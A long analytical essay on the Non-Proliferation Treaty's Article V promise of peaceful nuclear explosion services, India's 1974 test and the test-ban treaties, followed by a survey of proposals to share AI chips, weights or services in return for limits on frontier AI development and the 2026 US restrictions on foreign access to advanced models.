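Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India almost at once. According to CCNR, a Canadian group that campaigns on nuclear issues, Canada formally ended the cooperation in May 1976, after talks on stricter safeguards failed. India lost much of the foreign help its civil programme had relied on. It had to finish a Canadian-designed power reactor in Rajasthan by itself, and the reactor did not enter commercial service until 1981.

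The American response was milder than officials had planned. In October 1972 *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (Sisco 1972), a State Department briefing paper, had leaned towards a public statement of displeasure and an end to nuclear and space cooperation that could help India build weapons or missiles. Its legal notes help explain the later caution. The United States could have stopped sending enriched uranium to the power station at Tarapur, which would eventually have had to shut down. But India still owed $15 million for fuel and $73 million on the loan for the reactors, and might have refused to pay.

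In *CIRUS reactor's role in a U.S.-India nuclear agreement*, a 2005 talk, former Senate aide Paul Leventhal argued that the administration avoided a confrontation and concealed the role of American heavy water. He said Congress was angry when it found out, and so passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. That law required most countries that bought American reactors or fuel to open all their nuclear plants to inspection. India refused, and in 1982 France took over supplying fuel to Tarapur.

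India always had another country to turn to. The Soviet Union tried to discourage a test beforehand but did not criticise India afterwards, and it stepped in when Canada stopped supplying fuel and equipment. In France, according to the Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, the atomic energy commission congratulated its Indian counterpart by telegram while the foreign ministry began renegotiating contracts.

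To stop suppliers undercutting each other in this way, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, West Germany and Japan began meeting in London in 1975, and their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The rules it published in 1978 require buyers to promise explicitly not to use what they receive for any nuclear explosive device. If the 1956 agreements had included that promise, India could not have claimed that its test complied with them.

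Pakistan had started its own weapons programme in early 1972, before the test, and India's explosion strengthened the case for it.

### Why the treaty gained members

The test weakened the NPT at first. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) examines three countries that had signed the treaty but not ratified it. In Italy, the test set off a public debate in which some people called for an Italian bomb, and senior diplomats tried to delay ratification. In Japan, Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka said in June 1974 that the government was seriously reconsidering ratification. South Korean attitudes apparently did not change. All three countries still ratified the treaty, South Korea in April 1975, Italy in May 1975 and Japan in June 1976.

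O'Mahoney argues that the shock changed American and Canadian policy more than it changed opinion in the countries still deciding whether to ratify. Nixon had ordered in 1969 that nobody pressure other governments to ratify. In January 1972 he told Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, that Japan "might take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned", then asked Sato to forget the remark. Five days after the Indian test, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's secretary of state, ordered a review of the policy. By 1975 he was telling the Japanese that ratification would simplify exports of American nuclear equipment to them.

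Canada was blunter. Its cabinet decided in December 1974 that South Korea could have a Canadian power reactor only if it ratified the treaty, and the foreign minister told Seoul this in a letter on 6 January 1975. On 23 January, ministers in Seoul agreed to recommend ratification, and by 26 February the Canadian embassy knew that President Park Chung Hee had decided to ratify. Several earlier historians credited the US Congress, which held up a loan for another Korean reactor, but the resolution to hold up the loan came on 7 March, after Park's decision. This order of events makes South Korea the strongest of O'Mahoney's three cases, although ratification did not end Park's secret weapons programme, which ran until December 1976.

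The Italian case is nearly as strong, because Italy's leaders gave the reason. Trudeau told them in March 1975 that Canada would consider their request for uranium once they had ratified. Prime Minister Aldo Moro later explained that Western suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries" on ratification. Washington also hinted that loans for four Italian power stations might depend on it. The Japanese case is less clear. Japan was worried about its fuel supply, but it was also settling inspection terms with the IAEA and needed assurance that Nixon's advice no longer applied. In mid-1974, an American plan to sell reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither a party to the treaty, had also helped Japanese opponents of ratification, who asked what parties got that others did not.

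O'Mahoney corrects the common claim that the same pressure brought West Germany and the Netherlands into the treaty. Their parliaments had approved it before India's test. He also does not argue that pressure was the only reason the other three joined.

In all three cases the suppliers' leverage came from uranium, reactors and loans, which fall under Article IV. These countries were building power stations that needed fuel every year, so the threat of losing it was immediate. A threat to withhold peaceful explosions would not have had the same effect, because none of the three countries had any use for them.

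### What a working service would have changed

India's test was not legally a failure of Article V, although the article was meant to make such devices unnecessary. India was not a party to the treaty and had no right to services under it, and no unanswered request for a service led a party to test its own device. The offer to states outside the treaty came only in 1975, a year after India's test.

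A better version of the charge is that Article V failed to draw India into the treaty. This is partly fair, since India had complained in 1968 that the article obliged nobody to supply anything. But even with a binding obligation, India would still have had Chinese nuclear weapons across its border, no security guarantee it trusted, and a public that regarded the treaty as discriminatory.

A National Security Council study of 1 September 1972 included the option of offering India an explosion service, under the heading "Undercut India's Pretext for Developing a PNE Device". The United States, possibly with the Soviet Union, would offer the service once some uses looked economically attractive, on condition that India gave up its own test. According to the study, India would probably refuse, because accepting would mean losing its public justification for the programme and the prestige of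 a test. The study also warned that the offer would reward a state that had refused the treaty, and might encourage Indians who were promoting civil explosions. A month later Sisco called the offer "not a promising idea". If Perkovich's dates are right, Gandhi approved the final preparations in the month the study appeared.

The officials were probably right about her answer, but the offer might have been worth making. If a credible service had been available, Singh could not so easily have told Schneider that India was interested in mining. Refusing the service would have exposed India's motive, and might have made it easier for Canada and the United States to react together. American analysts thought the decision was evenly balanced, so something small could have changed it. The study argued that even a delay would have helped, by giving the treaty time to become established.

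But the service could not have met the purpose Singh gave, which was to keep India abreast of the technology. A sealed canister that foreign technicians lowered into a hole and fired would have taught Indian engineers very little. The joint projects that the Atomic Energy Commission proposed in November 1964 came closer to what India wanted, because they offered a share in the work and some of the prestige. But they would also have given Indian scientists experience with nuclear explosions, so an offer generous enough to interest India would have moved it closer to the bomb the offer was supposed to prevent.

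## Why was Article V never carried out?

Weak demand seems a better explanation than India's 1974 test for why nobody received an explosion under Article V. The United States had been cutting its civil programme's budget since 1970 and fired its last civil shot in May 1973. Civil explosions rarely beat ordinary methods, so governments had little reason to ask for one. Many governments did want canals and harbours, but the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was an obstacle to digging them with nuclear explosions. The suppliers also delayed the arrangements, which raises doubt about whether they ever meant to deliver.

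### Nobody asked

Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who took part in the negotiations, writes that no state ever officially requested an explosion service. He attributes this to the danger of radioactive contamination and the lack of a convincing practical need. The IAEA's records show no such request either. The few governments that approached the agency wanted only information, advice or a preliminary screening.

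Perhaps nobody requested a peaceful nuclear explosion because the service was not ready to order. It had no agreed price and no finished application, and the suppliers had signed no agreement to provide it.

If a supplier had turned down a sound request, we could blame unwilling suppliers. If a government had turned down a firm offer, the product was probably poor. If lawyers had stopped a project that both sides wanted, that would suggest the test-ban treaty was the obstacle. Only the plan for a harbour at Cape Keraudren in Australia went far enough to provide evidence about the cause. It was an American experiment and not a service under Article V, but both governments were interested and it seems to have lapsed for commercial reasons, which favours the economic explanation.

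According to Timerbaev, even Gerald Johnson, who directed the Plowshare work at Livermore, later said he strongly believed that civil nuclear explosives had no practical economic use in the United States, then or in the foreseeable future.

The Soviet case is harder to explain, because by the 1970s Soviet engineers were successfully using nuclear explosions at home to make storage caverns and seal runaway gas wells. Romania and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies, were asking the IAEA about uses for oil wells and natural gas. Those uses needed contained explosions, which the 1963 treaty allowed. Either ordinary methods were good enough for the two countries, or Moscow did not encourage them to go further. Timerbaev's account of Article V mentions neither an offer nor a refusal, but letters between the three governments might show which explanation is right.

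### What the suppliers intended

The argument that the suppliers acted in bad faith rests on what they did after 1968. The US Atomic Energy Commission had no legal authority to sell explosions commercially, and it told Congress that the treaty required no particular level of effort. The three depositary governments (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) never opened talks on the special agreement that Article V called for, and in 1975 they blocked an attempt by eight countries to make them start. On 23 September 1977 the IAEA's Board put aside the advisory group's report on how to arrange explosions. The next month, the same three governments opened negotiations on a complete test ban that would also have suspended civil explosions.

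American actions before 1968 suggest that the promise was more than a bargaining chip. In the test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963, years before the United States needed something to offer in the NPT, American negotiators wanted an exemption for civil explosions. According to Timerbaev, Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation in 1963, asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for the exemption. Khrushchev was opposed, and on President Kennedy's advice Harriman did not insist. The United States then spent tens of millions of dollars on gas experiments and years studying a canal through Panama, much more than a bargaining chip required.

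It is easier to support the milder charge that the suppliers neglected the promise whenever it conflicted with something they wanted more. President Johnson postponed a cratering test in 1966 partly to protect the non-proliferation talks, and in 1977 the three governments put a test ban ahead of civil explosions. Article V's loose wording let them choose those priorities.

India's test does not seem to have made the suppliers less willing to provide peaceful explosions, at least in public. In the thirteen months after it, the IAEA expanded its arrangements for handling requests, and the parties to the treaty extended the offer to states outside it. The test mattered more in the 1990s, when diplomats could cite it as an example of what a government could do under the name of a peaceful explosion.

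Governments probably did not think the suppliers were withholding much of value, or they would have complained about it at the conferences that review the treaty every five years, as they did about other articles. The Acronym Institute's *The NPT and Early RevCons* (2000) summarises the first four conferences, from 1975 to 1990. Non-nuclear states objected to export controls and to the lack of binding guarantees against nuclear attack, and disputes over disarmament prevented the conferences of 1980 and 1990 from agreeing on a final declaration. The summary lists no dispute over peaceful explosions. The eight countries had raised the special agreement in 1975, but according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Short History of the NPT Review Process, 1970-2000* (2019), the parties increasingly saw Article V as an obsolete part of the treaty that was "best ignored".

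### Debris across a border

The 1963 treaty bans an underground explosion if its radioactive debris turns up outside the territory of the state "under whose jurisdiction or control" the explosion takes place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, an analysis of the later comprehensive ban, explains that the 1963 text covers "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests because the negotiators wanted to stop states from passing off weapon tests as civil projects. The NPT's wording closed much the same gap five years later.

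The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions that spread radioactive debris outside the country where they take place, and it sets no minimum amount. A cratering explosion always releases some debris, and by the 1960s monitoring stations could detect traces of it very far away. Read strictly, the treaty therefore allowed a crater only where all the measurable debris would come down inside the country. The Soviet Union and Australia could at least hope to meet that condition, but Panama, which is about 80 kilometres across at the existing canal, could not. At a harbour, the tide would also carry contaminated water out to sea.

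The treaty also did not make clear whose borders counted when one country carried out an explosion in another. If American technicians fired an American device in Egypt, Egypt would have jurisdiction over the ground, but the United States would control the device. If the explosion counted as American, any debris in Egypt would already be outside American territory, and keeping the debris inside Egypt would not have helped. Governments would probably have agreed that the host's borders counted, but they never had to decide.

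The superpowers did not enforce the rule strictly against each other. Debris from Soviet and American craters crossed borders in 1965, 1968 and 1971, leading to nothing worse than protests and requests for an explanation. The treaty still influenced their plans. Timerbaev writes that it forced the Soviet Union to give up plans to divert its northern rivers with nuclear explosions. Nordyke's history puts more weight on the environmental objections that ended the river schemes in the mid-1980s. Both may be right, since the treaty could have ruled out blasting years before the government dropped the canal itself.

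In 1967 William Foster promised consultations on any amendment to the Limited Test Ban Treaty that a feasible project required, but no government ever formally proposed one for civil explosions. When the parties finally met in January 1991 to consider amending that treaty, the proposal was to ban underground explosions as well.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty therefore largely explains why nobody received a canal or a harbour, and it would have been an obstacle even if the engineering had worked. But it does not explain why nobody received a contained explosion, which remained legal and which the Soviet Union used at home more than a hundred times. The treaty's debris rule was already five years old when governments signed the NPT, so they could have known that excavation, one of the most attractive uses, was mostly out of reach.

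### Limits on yield

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing weapons above 150 kilotons. Either could have evaded the limit by calling a bigger test civil, so in 1976 they signed what the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* calls a companion treaty on peaceful explosions. The treaty, reprinted by the National Academies, covers all their civil underground explosions after 31 March 1976. It limits each explosion to 150 kilotons. Devices fired together may total up to 1.5 megatons, but if the total exceeds 150 kilotons, the other side must be able to measure each explosion separately.

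The Cape Keraudren plan would have broken the limit of 150 kilotons per device, because it used five devices of 200 kilotons each. Seven devices of 150 kilotons would have been legal and slightly more powerful in total. The limit therefore allowed large excavations but made them more expensive, since very large single devices provided the cheapest explosive power.

The Atomic Energy Commission's 1964 prices show how much this mattered. Even a 10-kiloton device cost $350,000, so ten 150-kiloton devices would have cost at least $3.5 million for 1.5 megatons, or about $2.30 per ton of explosive power. That is nearly eight times the price per ton of a single two-megaton device, though still far below the price of TNT.

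These limits can't have contributed much to the failure of Article V. American work on civil explosions had almost stopped by 1976, and the most successful Soviet explosions were far smaller than 150 kilotons. Neither treaty entered into force until 1990, although both governments had said they would respect the 150-kiloton limit in the meantime.

In the test-ban talks that began in October 1977, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain planned to ban weapon tests in the main treaty and to cover civil explosions in an attached protocol. The protocol was to set a moratorium on civil explosions until someone found a way to conduct them without any military benefit. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, accepted a moratorium that November, even though Soviet engineers were still using such explosions regularly. The talks ended in 1980 without a treaty, and the Soviet programme continued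 until 1988, but Brezhnev's acceptance had shown that the country with the most to offer under Article V was ready to stop.

### Unfulfilled or breached?

No non-nuclear state ever received any benefit of a peaceful explosion through Article V, but it is hard to show that anyone broke the promise. The duty covered only potential benefits, so the United States could say that it had never developed an application worth having.

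The Soviet Union could not say that as easily, because its own ministries kept requesting more explosions. It could answer instead that no non-nuclear state had asked for one. Article V says that non-nuclear states "shall be able to obtain" the benefits, and it is difficult to prove that a state could not obtain something it never requested.

The strongest argument that Article V was breached concerns the duty to begin negotiating the special agreement as soon as possible after the treaty entered into force. That duty did not depend on whether the technology worked, and after five years nobody had begun negotiating. The suppliers could reply that the IAEA's advisory group was a beginning, or that the duty fell on every party, so any fault was widely shared. But the three depositaries had refused a request to start consultations, so they would bear more of the fault than, for example, Ghana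 or Peru, which had made the request.

Even a clear breach of Article V would have done little measurable harm, because hardly anyone wanted to buy the peaceful nuclear explosions whose supply a special agreement would have governed.

### China's defence of civil explosions

When negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in Geneva in January 1994, the United States and Russia had ended their peaceful nuclear explosion programmes, but China wanted to keep the option. Johnson (2009), a researcher who reported on the talks from Geneva, writes in the history *Unfinished Business* that most delegations at first expected China to trade this demand for something it wanted more. They became less sure as China kept putting effort and prestige into it.

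China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country with little energy and few minerals per person could not "abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology". A Chinese general acknowledged that the superpowers had given up their programmes because of environmental worries and poor returns, but said this did not cancel the possible benefits. To limit the risk of proliferation, China proposed that only the nuclear-weapon states carry out civil explosions, under strict international monitoring.

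According to the Federation of American Scientists, China also cited Article V. This had some logic, since a complete ban would make the promise impossible to keep. But Article V gives rights to states without nuclear weapons, and China was a nuclear-weapon state that had joined the NPT only in 1992. The article does not entitle nuclear-weapon states to keep exploding devices for their own mines and oil fields.

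India proposed an amendment that would have allowed civil explosions by any party that "had conducted a peaceful nuclear explosion", which meant India. Johnson thinks India wanted recognition as a nuclear power and, not expecting to get it, also wanted to make difficulties for China. Pakistan, usually close to China, opposed any exception, arguing that so-called peaceful explosions contributed to proliferation.

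In February 1996 China unexpectedly gained some support. Russia informally revived the moratorium idea from the 1977 talks. Iran presented a complete draft treaty that let four-fifths of the parties approve a particular civil explosion in exceptional circumstances. Several governments that had opposed civil explosions were interested because they expected nobody would ever meet the condition.

Campaign groups then pointed out that both proposals would allow an explosion if it brought no military benefit, so weapons laboratories could claim a reason to set up teams to design one. Such a clause, though meant to prevent civil explosions, might have kept weapons designers in work. Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and Mexico opposed both proposals. Mexico had written the first draft of Article V in 1967, but its deputy foreign minister, Sergio González Gálvez, now suggested leaving civil explosions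 out of the test ban treaty altogether, and told China that the parties could amend it later.

China retreated in steps. It first privately suggested to the other nuclear powers an article letting the parties approve civil explosions by consensus. Non-nuclear delegations and campaigners objected again when this became known, and on 28 May the chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, presented a draft without such a provision. On 6 June Sha said that China could accept a temporary ban. On 18 June China proposed that every review conference should consider lifting it. Canada, which had long opposed civil explosions, then helped China rewrite the proposal and move it to Article VIII, on reviewing the treaty, so that a conference would consider the question only if a party asked. Ramaker included the new wording in his draft of 28 June, and it stayed in the final text.

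Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, as quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bans any "nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and forbids causing, encouraging or taking part in one. If the treaty were in force, both a supplier that fired a device for another country and the country that asked for it would violate the treaty.

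Article VIII leaves a small opening, which works as follows:

1. Ten years after the treaty enters into force, the parties hold a review conference, unless a majority decides otherwise.
2. If any party asks, the conference must consider whether to permit underground explosions for peaceful purposes.
3. If the conference agrees by consensus, it begins work on an amendment that must rule out any military benefit.
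4. An amendment conference must then adopt the amendment by a majority, with no party voting against.
5. The amendment takes effect 30 days after every party that voted for it has ratified it.

Any single party can block legal approval of civil nuclear explosions at either conference. According to the American analysis, such explosions therefore could not become legal without US consent, provided that the United States is a party. Johnson thinks the wording was just ambiguous enough for China to say that the possibility remained open. The condition on military benefit makes approval even less likely, because nobody has ever designed a nuclear explosive that could not serve as a weapon.

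### What is left of Article V

In February 2000 the Acronym Institute described Article V as superseded by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). That May the NPT review conference was more careful, agreeing in its final document that the parties were to interpret Article V in light of the CTBT. Removing the article would have required amending the NPT, which any nuclear-weapon state could block, whereas a shared interpretation needed only the conference's agreement.

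The NPT parties were relying on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which was not in force and still is not. It cannot take effect until 44 named states with nuclear reactors ratify it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the US Senate had rejected it in October 1999, seven months before the conference. By March 2026, 187 states had signed it and 178 had ratified it, but nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the US failure to ratify.

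At China's insistence, Article VIII of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lets a review conference consider permitting peaceful nuclear explosions, but this provision can't be used yet because the treaty is not in force. Even if the nine states whose ratification is still required had all ratified at the end of 2026, the treaty would have entered into force 180 days later, in 2027, and the first review would normally have come in 2037.

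Until then, Article V remains part of the NPT. The 2000 statement did not by itself ban anything, but the 1963 treaty still covers debris, and the 1976 treaty still limits the United States and Russia to 150 kilotons. States that have signed the test-ban treaty also have a general duty in international law not to defeat its purpose before it enters into force. If the parties ever permitted civil explosions through Article VIII of the test-ban treaty, Article V's terms on price and discrimination would presumably apply. In practice, a government that invoked Article V today would have no supplier and no procedure for completing a project, and a large majority of states would oppose the explosion.

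The 2026 review conference neither strengthened nor withdrew the reading of 2000, because it adopted nothing. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) reports that the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, put forward four versions of an outcome document without reaching agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, the draft supported the test-ban treaty and opposed any return to testing, despite American objections.

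Talk of renewed testing could matter more in the long run. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* warns that President Donald Trump's threat to resume nuclear tests has put the norm against them at risk. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* collects statements in which the United States and China accuse each other of testing. These disputes are about weapons, but if a nuclear power did resume testing, the parties would have less reason to interpret Article V in light of a ban that others were ignoring. Renewed testing would still not create a worthwhile use for peaceful nuclear explosions, such as in gas fields or canals, and the lack of one did more than any treaty to leave Article V unused.

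### What the other states received

The non-nuclear states received nothing specifically in return for the lapsed promise. They did get the text of a test ban, which many had wanted far more than explosion services. But the nuclear powers had already committed in the NPT's preamble to seek an end to all nuclear weapon tests, so the ban can hardly count as a substitute for Article V.

The test-ban treaty has also brought some civil benefits. Its network of 307 certified monitoring facilities detects explosions and also supplies data for tsunami warnings, a use that the states supporting the treaty mentioned in their September 2025 declaration. The benefit is modest, and nobody offered it as compensation for Article V.

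No government seems to have asked for a peaceful nuclear explosion under Article V. In 1996 some of the strongest opponents of civil explosions were countries with rights under the article, including Australia, which had once hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig a harbour, and Mexico. Iran was the only non-nuclear party to propose a treaty text that would have kept the option, and its foreign minister presented the draft as a compromise between other governments' positions.

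## Who proposes AI services in exchange for not building frontier AI?

Nobody seems to have published a proposal with quite the terms of Article V, in which most countries would promise never to build frontier AI and a few suppliers would let them use theirs. Most proposals offer benefits to countries that accept safety rules, and leave them free to build frontier models within those rules. The few proposals for other countries not to build frontier AI come mostly from writers on American strategy, who have particular governments in mind. Companies already sell AI services in most of the world without a treaty, and in June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could stop them.

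### Chips, weights and services

The proposals offer advanced chips, model weights or AI services, and writers often don't distinguish between them. A country that receives chips can train its own models if it also has the engineers, data and electricity. A country that receives a model's weights can keep using the model even if relations with the supplier worsen. If a country receives only a service, the supplier can monitor, limit or end the country's use of the model.

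Chips are roughly like the reactors and uranium that countries obtained under Article IV. Model weights are like the nuclear device, so only an AI service resembles an explosion under Article V.

But an AI service can leak capabilities in a way that a sealed canister could not, because developers can train a new model on a better one's answers, a practice called distillation. Leicht's spring 2026 essay *Cut Off* cites reports that companies six to nine months behind the frontier, such as China's DeepSeek, owe part of their success to distillation. Under the IAEA's rules, observers would have checked that nobody collected an explosion's revealing debris, but an AI supplier can't withhold the answers from customers, because they are paying for them.

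The usual way of classifying the offers doesn't separate weights from services. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides benefit sharing into sharing the resources for building AI, such as chips, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing money. Access covers both a model that people use through a website and a model that anyone can download. Grouping the two makes sense if the aim is for more people to use AI, but the difference matters more if the aim is to keep the number of developers small, because a supplier can close a website but can't take back a downloaded model.

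Open weights also offer a chance to learn the technology, which India found missing from Article V. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), open weights spread the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as to benefit from it, and let communities in developing regions study and adapt frontier models.

### Benefits in return for safety rules

The best-known proposal, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), takes its name from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. It suggests that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group of states with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. Those that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in poorer regions. All members would work together to keep outsiders from undercutting the first two commitments, mainly through export controls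 on chips and cloud computing.

Recipients would help decide what they received. O'Keefe lists subsidised use of frontier models, help with adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for local engineers, and cash. He warns against handing over chips or weights that a country could keep after breaking the agreement. Article V's custody rule rests on the same reasoning, but he applies it to only part of the offer.

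In return, members would accept regulation. Under O'Keefe's proposal, a member with the money and chips could still build frontier AI, subject to the common standards. The members would try to prevent non-members from developing or possessing high-risk systems. This reverses the arrangement in the NPT, where states gave up nuclear explosive devices by joining. Here the states that stayed out would lose the option to build, to the extent that export controls could stop them.

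An intergovernmental body would set the standards, and each government would apply them at home. Inspectors from the body and other member states would check compliance, and the group could expel a state that broke the rules and cut it off from frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe thinks states would not currently trust an international regulator to govern their AI industries directly. He leaves open whether non-democracies could join and concedes that some people in poorer countries think the IAEA's sharing programmes have fallen short.

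Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes the nuclear comparison more explicit. He proposes an international AI agency that would write safety standards, check whether states followed them, and promote access to AI. Under a supporting "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Only a handful of countries would need to take an active part, since the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the chip supply chain.

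Belfield's "NPT for AI" is modelled on Article III of the treaty, which allows exports of nuclear material only to states that accept inspection. A country that accepted the standards could buy the chips and train frontier models with them. Belfield points out that chips are hard to stockpile, because a new generation soon makes the old one uncompetitive. A threat to stop deliveries would therefore work much like the pressure from suppliers that helped bring Italy and South Korea into the NPT.

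### One frontier project for the allies

Belfield's paper also contains an offer that looks more like Article V. The United States and its allies would pool money with the big AI companies to train frontier models in one joint project, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Participating countries could then use the results in one of two ways.

In the first, the model stays with the project, and users' software in each country sends it requests through a programming interface. This is a service in the sense of Article V. In the second, the project sends the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which adapts the model and offers it to local users. Inspectors would watch for copying and for alterations that made the model dangerous. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under IAEA supervision. The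 first way is more secure, while the second is more efficient and gives governments the weights, which some may want.

At first, the allies would put in money, chips, talent and energy, and give up nothing else. In a later phase, the makers of the most advanced chips might sell them first, or even only, to the joint project, which would absorb the remaining private and national frontier projects. Belfield stresses that nobody would ban other developers, who could still train smaller models or build on the project's models. But a country whose own project could no longer buy the chips would have to rely on the joint one, much as if it had signed a promise not to build frontier AI.

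Belfield thinks the US government is more likely to make the joint project's decisions and notify or consult the other countries than to share power through unanimity, majority votes or votes weighted by contribution. The other countries could complain or withdraw. Their bargaining power would come from what they supplied, so a country with no chips, money or special skills would have little. In a footnote, Belfield says that the bargaining power of such countries needs more research.

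### Offers meant to make a country hold back

Justen's blog post *Sharing the AI Windfall* has the plainest discussion of offering a state something in return for stopping AI development. It covers what the United States could gain by sharing the benefits of AI. Justen suggests that the United States could give allies monitored access to its best unreleased models in exchange for help stopping the spread of dangerous AI. It could also offer rivals narrow AI systems useful mainly for defence if they credibly committed to stop some high-risk development and not to steal American models.

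Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade a state to make a large sacrifice. If the United States asked a state to give up its advanced AI programme, that state might demand a share of power, such as a say in decisions about the most advanced models. Article V offered benefits but no power, which is partly why Brazil and India refused it.

Dennis and colleagues give a similar exchange as one of several reasons for sharing. If leading states credibly promised other governments part of the profits and useful technology, a recipient might do better by cutting its own AI investment than by entering a risky race. But in some models of competition, sharing technology can bring a country close enough to the leader that racing becomes worthwhile. That danger is greater with chips and weights than with a service, although a country could still narrow the gap by distilling the model behind the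 service.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government help other countries get useful AI applications without requiring a promise in return. This is partly to reduce their demand for "sovereign frontier compute", meaning national computing capacity big enough for frontier AI. The proposal shares the aim of Article V, but a country would remain free to decide to build frontier AI later. For the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, CNAS recommends data centres with safeguards to keep the two countries from overtaking the US in computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes using chips as leverage for deals with countries that are not firmly on either side. These last two proposals concern chips, so they are closer to Article IV.

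### Sharing as a matter of fairness

Other proposals start from what poorer countries need. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, defines benefit sharing as a fair distribution of AI's gains "under conditions of safety". It combines redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The last element resembles the NPT, but it covers only dangerous capabilities, so a country could still develop a capable model without them.

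*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), a companion post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives examples prepared for the 2026 AI summit in India. They include shared computing hubs, datasets in many languages, pooled patents and a commitment to open-weight models. Most of these would help countries build AI for themselves, and none requires them to forgo building it.

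The foundation ICT4Peace (2026) argues that rules against extreme risks will not win broad support unless the same bargain includes access to AI, and cites the NPT's promise of peaceful technology as a precedent. It would have countries adapt open models and pool computing power, so they would hold the technology themselves, whereas under Article V the nuclear-weapon states would have kept custody of the explosives. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also favours technology transfer to developing countries, through "controlled" flows of computing power, algorithms, data and applications.

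The table compares the proposals with the most definite terms.

| Proposal | What a recipient gets | What it does in return | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | A choice of model access, computing capacity, training or cash | Regulates frontier AI and helps restrict outsiders | Members, through common standards |
| Belfield, chips agreement | Advanced chips | Meets international safety standards | Exporting states, on an agency's findings |
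| Belfield, joint project | A service, or weights in licensed hands | Contributes resources; may lose its own frontier project | Mainly the US government |
| *Sharing the AI Windfall*, offer to rivals | Narrow defensive AI | Stops some high-risk development | The United States and the rival |
| CNAS, applications | AI applications | Nothing, though the US hopes it will want less computing power | The US government and the buyer |

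### Access without a treaty

Hundreds of millions of people already use AI services that companies sell or give away. According to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), the market has spread some consumer AI widely around the world. No treaty requires companies to serve any country, and governments have not had to promise anything about their own models to get these services.

Dennis and colleagues found that in January 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. Claude was also unavailable in Libya, Myanmar and Venezuela. None of these countries could have gained access by promising not to build frontier AI, because nobody was offering that trade.

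Price is also a barrier. The standard paid version of ChatGPT then cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year. That is at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries, which is at most $1,145 a year. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly, but Leicht points out that the newest models have grown more expensive to run and that each additional user takes up scarce chips. A subsidy could therefore help a poor country even where anyone can subscribe. Governments have offered little so far. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export credit agency approved nearly $8 million to help foreign buyers purchase American AI.

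The United States has since become more eager to sell AI abroad. In July 2025, President Trump's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* directed the Commerce Department to seek industry proposals for complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, and directed federal agencies to help finance the packages it chose. The order's stated aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. It does not require buyers to give up building their own models, so a package could include the means to build them.

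### The restrictions of 2026

Less than a year after that order, the same department cut foreigners off from the best American models. Companies had already begun to restrict access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to a small group of mostly American companies. OpenAI then limited the release of a similar model. Leicht saw this as the start of a trend and predicted that the US government would eventually use its control over access to get other things it wanted.

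On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, citing national security. The order covered citizens of allied countries and, according to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Presumably Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough.

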